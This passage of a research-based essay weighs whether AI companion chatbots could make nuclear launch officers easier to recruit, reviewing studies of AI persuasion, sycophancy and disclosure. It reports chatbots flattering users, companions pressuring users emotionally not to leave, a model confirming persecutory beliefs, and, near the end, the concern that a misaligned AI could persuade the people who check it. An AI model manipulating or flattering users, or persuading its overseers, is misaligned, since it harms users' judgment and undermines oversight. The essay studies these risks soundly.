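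Users generally think companions do them good. In that survey, 77 percent said they often or sometimes felt better after talking to one, and only 7 percent said it sometimes made them feel lonely. The wider public is more doubtful. In a June 2026 Pew Research Center survey, more Americans said chatbots hurt than help people who use them for loneliness, depression or stress.

The argument that AI companions protect officers from recruitment holds only if the companions relieve loneliness for longer than an evening and loneliness makes people easier to recruit. The trials provide only partial evidence of lasting relief. The evidence on recruitment is weaker still, since victims of romance scams were not reliably lonelier than other people on the same sites. If loneliness has little to do with who gets recruited, easing it would make an officer happier but not much less likely to be recruited.

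An AI companion could also weaken an officer's other protection, the people around him. His friends on the crew might notice an acquaintance asking him odd questions, but only if the officer still spent time with them. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports that flattering chatbots can make human company seem like harder work. *Self-Expansion Through AI* (2026) notes that heavy, dependent use may worsen loneliness most in people who already have little social support.

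Nobody has tested whether people with an AI companion are more or less likely to trust a stranger who wants something. The answer probably depends on what the companion replaces. An officer with friends nearby might use it instead of spending an evening with them, while the lieutenant who eats alone upstairs might otherwise have no company. He has the most to gain from it and is also the most likely to come to depend on it. Texting with another person relieved loneliness better than a chatbot did, so his squadron could probably help him more by making sure that somebody ate with him.

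## Whether chatbots change beliefs and behavior

An officer can talk to a chatbot every evening, and miss it when he stops, without changing his mind about anything important. Researchers studying whether chatbots change minds have mostly used paid volunteers who discuss politics with one for a few minutes and have no attachment to it. A few studies cover what people disclose to chatbots and what chatbots can get them to do, but none tested whether people would break a serious obligation when asked.

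### Ten points in nine minutes

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiments, which involved 76,977 adults in the UK. Each person discussed a political issue with one of 19 language models, the systems behind chatbots. The researchers told the model which side to argue. People rated their agreement with a policy statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average.

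People who talked to the leading models shifted their views by about 9 to 12 percentage points compared with those who had no persuasive conversation. Someone who began at 50 would typically end up near 60. Talking to a model was 41 to 52 percent more persuasive than reading a 200-word message it had written. A month after people talked to GPT-4o, 36 to 42 percent of the effect remained.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which AI was more persuasive than every group of human persuaders tested, including champion debaters and professional canvassers. Among people who initially opposed a policy, 48 percent supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to a human. But five to ten months later, AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect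 was too small to detect.

People seem to change their views less on questions where they have already taken sides. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) describes an experiment in which likely Trump voters moved 3.9 points toward Kamala Harris after talking for about six minutes to a chatbot that favored her. A launch officer's view of his duty is probably more like his choice of president than his opinion of a policy he has rarely thought about.

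### Facts worked better than personal attention

The 2025 experiments also tested what makes a chatbot persuasive. The table shows how much each change added to its effect.

| Change to the chatbot | Added effect, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Using ten times as much computing power to train it | 1.6 |
| Replacing an older version of GPT-4o with a newer one | 3.5 |
| Choosing the most persuasive of several possible replies (open models) | 2.3 |
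| Telling it to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Giving it information about the person | 0.4 |

To choose among replies, the researchers trained a second model to predict which one would change the person's opinion most. With this method, a small model that could run on a laptop became about as persuasive as the older GPT-4o.

Most of the successful changes also led the chatbot to make more factual claims. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that each additional claim added 0.3 points. The claims did not have to be true. When the researchers told the newer GPT-4o to use facts and evidence, the accurate share of its claims fell from 78 to 62 percent. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested seven models on 19,145 people and also found chatbots persuasive, more so than standard campaign advertisements. But they disagree that chatbots are generally more persuasive when told to rely on information.

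The 2026 comparison with human experts supports the idea that information helps chatbots persuade. Without restrictions, the AI wrote almost 300 words at a time with hardly any delay and made about 37 factual claims per conversation. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited its messages to the length and speed of a human debater's, it made about 12 claims and was no more persuasive than debaters who had practiced against it.

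These findings fit poorly with the idea that people are persuaded by whoever pays attention to them. Giving the model information about the person added less than half a point to its persuasive effect. Deep canvassing, in which the persuader listens without judgment and exchanges personal stories, worked less well than simply telling the model to be persuasive. However, the personal information covered only people's demographics, politics and views on the issue. A companion chatbot would have far more information after six months of conversations about an officer's marriage and moods, and these experiments do not show what difference that would make.

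### Conspiracy beliefs

An earlier experiment showed that chatbots could shift even beliefs thought to be stubborn. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) had 2,190 people who believed a conspiracy theory discuss it with GPT-4 Turbo, which answered each person's reasons with evidence. Their belief fell by about 20 percent, and the effect lasted at least two months.

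Follow-up studies suggest that the chatbot's evidence accounted for most of the effect. *Just the facts* tested eight versions of the conversation on 1,297 people, and most changes made little difference. *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, a study of 955 people, found that the method also worked when people thought they were talking to a human. But in later experiments, models with permission to lie could strengthen conspiracy beliefs as well as weaken them. Telling the models to use only accurate information made them much worse at spreading the theories.

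A chatbot might therefore persuade an officer to believe or reject a false rumor about his commanders. It would have more trouble talking him out of a well-founded grievance, such as the 2013 complaint that leaders did not listen.

### Are lonely or distrustful people easier to persuade?

None of these experiments appears to have tested whether loneliness or boredom makes people easier for a chatbot to persuade. This is the most important gap in the evidence, because the concern about missile crews depends on the answer. Studies of related traits give the idea little support.

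Hackenburg and colleagues checked whether 14 of their participants' characteristics affected AI's advantage over human persuaders, and only two clearly did. The advantage was larger among people who disagreed with the policy at the start, and slightly larger among those who knew less about the issue. Launch officers know a great deal about missile duty, so AI might have a smaller advantage on that subject. These results compare AI with human persuaders and do not show who is easiest to persuade overall.

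Attachment to a chatbot may not make it more persuasive either. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) found that neither a warmer chatbot nor one that took account of the person's situation earned more trust. People who trusted the chatbot's competence changed their minds more, while those who trusted it emotionally changed their minds less. None of the measured personality traits predicted persuasion. The result for emotional trust is fragile, because people who trust a chatbot in one way probably trust it in the other too, and when two measures overlap that much, a statistical model can easily give them opposite effects by accident.

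People seem harder to persuade when they distrust the chatbot. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) found that a chatbot trying to correct participants' mistaken beliefs persuaded them less if researchers had first told them it was politically biased. Missile crews in 2013 distrusted their leaders, which is different from distrusting a chatbot. An officer who no longer believes his commander may believe a chatbot more readily, or he may be suspicious of everyone.

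*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), the 21-day trial that compared a companion chatbot with word games, found that lonelier people were no more likely than others to see the chatbot as humanlike. This is a small clue about whether lonely people are easier to influence, but the trial did not test persuasion.

The best evidence on the other side comes from real conversations. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used software to check 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude for signs that they could distort users' beliefs, replace their moral judgment or lead them to act against their own values. Severe cases of the most common kind, distorted beliefs, made up fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. The risk was higher when users seemed vulnerable, for example because they were in a crisis. That fits the concern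 about unhappy officers, but people in a crisis also ask chatbots harder questions, so they may not be any easier to mislead than they were before it.

Researchers could run a direct test with civilians. They could measure people's loneliness and boredom, then randomly give half of them a companion chatbot for a month and the other half an ordinary search tool. At the end, both groups would hear the same argument from the companion or from a stranger. The test would show whether lonely people are easier to persuade, whether attachment to the chatbot adds to the effect, and whether any added effect carries over to someone new. It would also show whether a chatbot's influence grows over several weeks, which experiments with a single short conversation cannot show.

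### How agreement can harden a grievance

Chatbots can also influence people through sycophancy, the tendency to agree with and flatter the user. Suppose a lieutenant writes that her supervisor gave an instructor's job to someone less qualified, and that she now speaks to the supervisor only when she has to. A sycophantic chatbot replies, "You earned that job, and he doesn't deserve your respect. Pulling back is a healthy way to protect yourself." A better reply might be, "That sounds really disappointing. Did he tell you how he made the decision?" The first reply is more pleasant to read, but it is based only on her side of the story and approves of behavior that could make her working life worse.

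In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found this kind of flattery in all 11 models they tested. On average, the models approved of users' actions 49 percent more often than humans did. The researchers also gave the models posts from an online forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. The models sided with the writer in 51 percent of cases where the forum had decided the writer was at fault.

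They then tested how such agreement affects people. In one experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot that either approved or disapproved of their behavior. Afterward, those who received approval rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale. They were also about half a point less willing to apologize, make amends or change their behavior. In other experiments, people imagined themselves in a conflict, read a reply and wrote to the other person. Three-quarters admitted fault or apologized after a critical reply, compared with half after a flattering one.

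Neither a friendly tone nor telling people that the reply came from a human changed these judgments. Flattery had more effect on people who thought the adviser was objective. A businesslike chatbot could therefore harden a grievance as effectively as a loving companion, and perhaps more so. The effects held across the demographic and personality traits that Cheng and colleagues measured, which did not include loneliness.

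This is the closest evidence on whether a chatbot could deepen an officer's grievance, and it is fairly convincing for a short conversation. But the researchers had no neutral chatbot for comparison, so they cannot tell how much the flattering one hardened people's views and how much the critical one softened them. The conflicts were also with individuals, such as friends or relatives, and the researchers asked about them immediately after the conversation. A grievance against the Air Force may last for years and have many other causes.

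People liked the flattering chatbots more, trusted them more and were 13 percent more inclined to use them again. A lieutenant whose chatbot agrees with her every evening might therefore keep going back to it, and become a little surer each time that her supervisor is entirely to blame. Nobody has followed people for long enough to know whether this happens. Even if it does, most people with a grievance never betray anyone. She is more likely to stay at odds with her supervisor, and then have one less person to tell when something else goes wrong.

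### What people tell chatbots

People are fairly comfortable telling chatbots about themselves, even when the chatbot is cold. In the month-long trial in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, participants rated their comfort with sharing personal information at an average of 68 out of 100. Chatbots that behaved as if they wanted a relationship raised this by only about 2.5 points compared with those that avoided one.

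The topic mattered more. In the first week, people who discussed emotional subjects were about 4 points more comfortable with sharing than those who discussed politics, and by the fourth week the gap was about 9 points. An officer who begins by complaining about his sleep may therefore find it easier to talk about his marriage a month later, even if the chatbot isn't unusually charming.

These ratings concern personal information, which an officer is mostly free to share. The trial did not test whether people would reveal what duty requires them to keep private. An officer might talk openly about his divorce but be very careful about his work, as many people with security clearances must be even with their own families. But personal and work matters are hard to keep apart when work is the cause of the trouble, since explaining why a shift was so bad may require saying what happened during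 it.

### From opinions to actions

Until recently, most experiments on AI persuasion measured only what people said they thought. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, also measured what they did. After a conversation of about seven minutes, 14,779 UK adults could sign a real petition with their name and email address. The causes included animal welfare and nuclear disarmament. A persuasive chatbot raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

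In one test from the experiments comparing AI with human experts, people received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. Talking to AI raised donations by about 21 pence per person, while talking to professional canvassers raised them by about 7 pence.

| What people did or said | Immediate effect of the chatbot | Later effect |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with a policy (scale of 0 to 100) | 12.9 points | 1.9 points after 5 to 10 months |
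| Signed a real petition | 12.8 and 19.7 more people in every 100 | No follow-up reported |
| Gave part of a £1 bonus to charity | 21 pence more per person | None detectable after about 4.5 months |
| Clicked a screen up to 100 times to raise money | 2.3 more clicks | No follow-up reported |

The chatbot barely affected the clicking task, which was dull and took some effort. Most of that small effect may have come from a single petition, on child poverty. The result suggests that persuasion weakens as an action becomes more demanding, but one task is not enough to prove it.

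The chatbot's effect on people's opinions was largely separate from its effect on whether they acted. The versions that changed opinions most did not collect the most signatures. Relying on facts about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions, but it was the worst of the eight strategies in the second experiment at getting people to sign. The chatbot changed opinions mainly among people who did not yet support the cause, and increased signing mainly among those who already did.

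This finding makes grievance look more important than the opinion studies do. An outsider who wanted an aggrieved officer's help might not have to change the officer's mind about his leaders, because the officer would already agree with the criticism. But many people who agree with a petition just haven't got around to signing it, so a reminder may be enough. An officer who is angry with his commander doesn't already intend to betray his country, so the finding may not apply to him.

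### The distance to a sworn duty

A chatbot could shift a launch officer's opinion by ten points without changing how he does his job. If he rated his support for nuclear disarmament at 20 out of 100 and a chatbot raised it to 30, he would still oppose it. Even if he came to favor it, he could do his job properly until his term ended, as people in many professions carry out policies they would not have chosen.

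Signing a petition takes a minute, breaks no promise and hurts nobody the signer knows. Helping a foreign agent would take longer, giving an officer time to reconsider, and would mean breaking a promise and hurting people the officer knows. Launch officers have also trained for situations in which someone might try to get information from them, while people get no training in resisting appeals from a children's charity.

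Experiments will never measure that last step directly, because trying would be wrong and the study would have to be too large. If one officer in 10,000 would betray secrets, the same invented figure as before, a study would need more than 200,000 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting that a chatbot had doubled the risk.

A chatbot could more plausibly lead an officer into smaller breaches, such as not mentioning a new online friend to his security office or putting off reporting that he isn't sleeping. Like signing a petition, these take little effort and can seem harmless, and the cheating at Malmstrom showed that many officers will stay silent about something that seems normal. An undecided officer might stay silent if a chatbot told him he was right not to make a fuss. The experiments on petitions and flattery make this believable, although neither set involved rules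 that people had sworn to follow.

### Companies, spies and AI systems with aims of their own

Most of the evidence is about commercial products. In interviews for *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026), people described chatbot companions that said they needed their users and kept asking for reassurance. Some users felt responsible for the companion's feelings and found it hard to leave. Interviews cannot show how common this is, but they are consistent with the experiments on manipulative goodbyes. Commercial chatbots also flatter people without being asked. In Claude's feedback data, Sharma and colleagues found that users gave more thumbs-up ratings than usual to conversations that could distort their judgment. A company that trains its chatbot to earn such ratings may accidentally make it more harmful.

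In a few cases, the same study found that Claude had confirmed users' elaborate beliefs that others were persecuting them, or had supported conspiracy theories that people then acted on in the real world. Other users sent personal messages that Claude had written for them and later regretted sending them. An ordinary chatbot can therefore contribute to changes in both beliefs and behavior, though rarely. The study does not indicate that anyone involved broke an official duty.

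The closest evidence on human adversaries who use AI comes from romance scams. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed 145 people who had worked in scam operations, many of them trafficking victims. The scammers were already using language models. In one operation the researchers examined closely, 87 percent of the staff did routine conversational work that AI could take over.

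The researchers also ran a trial in which 22 people texted for a week with one human and one AI, believing that both were human. They trusted the AI more, and 46 percent did what it asked, compared with 18 percent for the human. The difference was only about six people, and the research team behind the request meant them no harm. Still, the trial shows that a hidden AI can build trust over several days, and David Slater's exchange with his online contact was more like that than like a debate about policy. An AI that has to pass as human also couldn't send the fast, long replies that gave it an advantage in political arguments, so it would have to rely on trust.

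In each of these experiments, the researchers chose the goal and the model argued for it, so none of them shows whether AI systems manipulate people for aims of their own. Hackenburg and colleagues raise the concern that a system with the wrong objectives could use persuasion on the people responsible for checking it. Their results make that more worrying because they show that such a system could be good at persuasion, though not that it would have a reason to use it. To show that a system was seeking influence over launch officers, investigators would need to find it pursuing that goal without instructions, across many conversations. Flattery alone would not be enough evidence, since a chatbot with no goal related to an officer's job will flatter him too.

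### More attempts

AI could increase the danger without making any single officer easier to influence. An adversary with a small staff can hold only so many conversations in a day, so it has to choose whom to approach. With AI, it could approach many more people at little extra cost.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that each approach has a one-in-1,000 chance of getting an officer to disclose something. An adversary that approached 50 officers would have about a 5 percent chance of at least one success. Approaching all 500 would raise that chance to about 39 percent, even though each officer would be just as hard to influence.

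There are only about 500 launch officers, and once an adversary has approached them all, further attempts help less because an officer who ignored the first stranger will probably ignore the fifth. The adversary also has to get a reply. Participants in the persuasion experiments were paid to take part, and Hackenburg and colleagues think that getting people to engage at all may be the main obstacle outside a study.

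More attempts also give the Air Force more chances to notice the campaign. If one officer in ten reported an approach, a campaign aimed at 50 officers would produce about five reports, and one aimed at all 500 would produce about 50. A security office would be unlikely to miss 50 similar reports from three bases. But officers would report far fewer approaches if they expected to be taken off alert duty for having answered a message.
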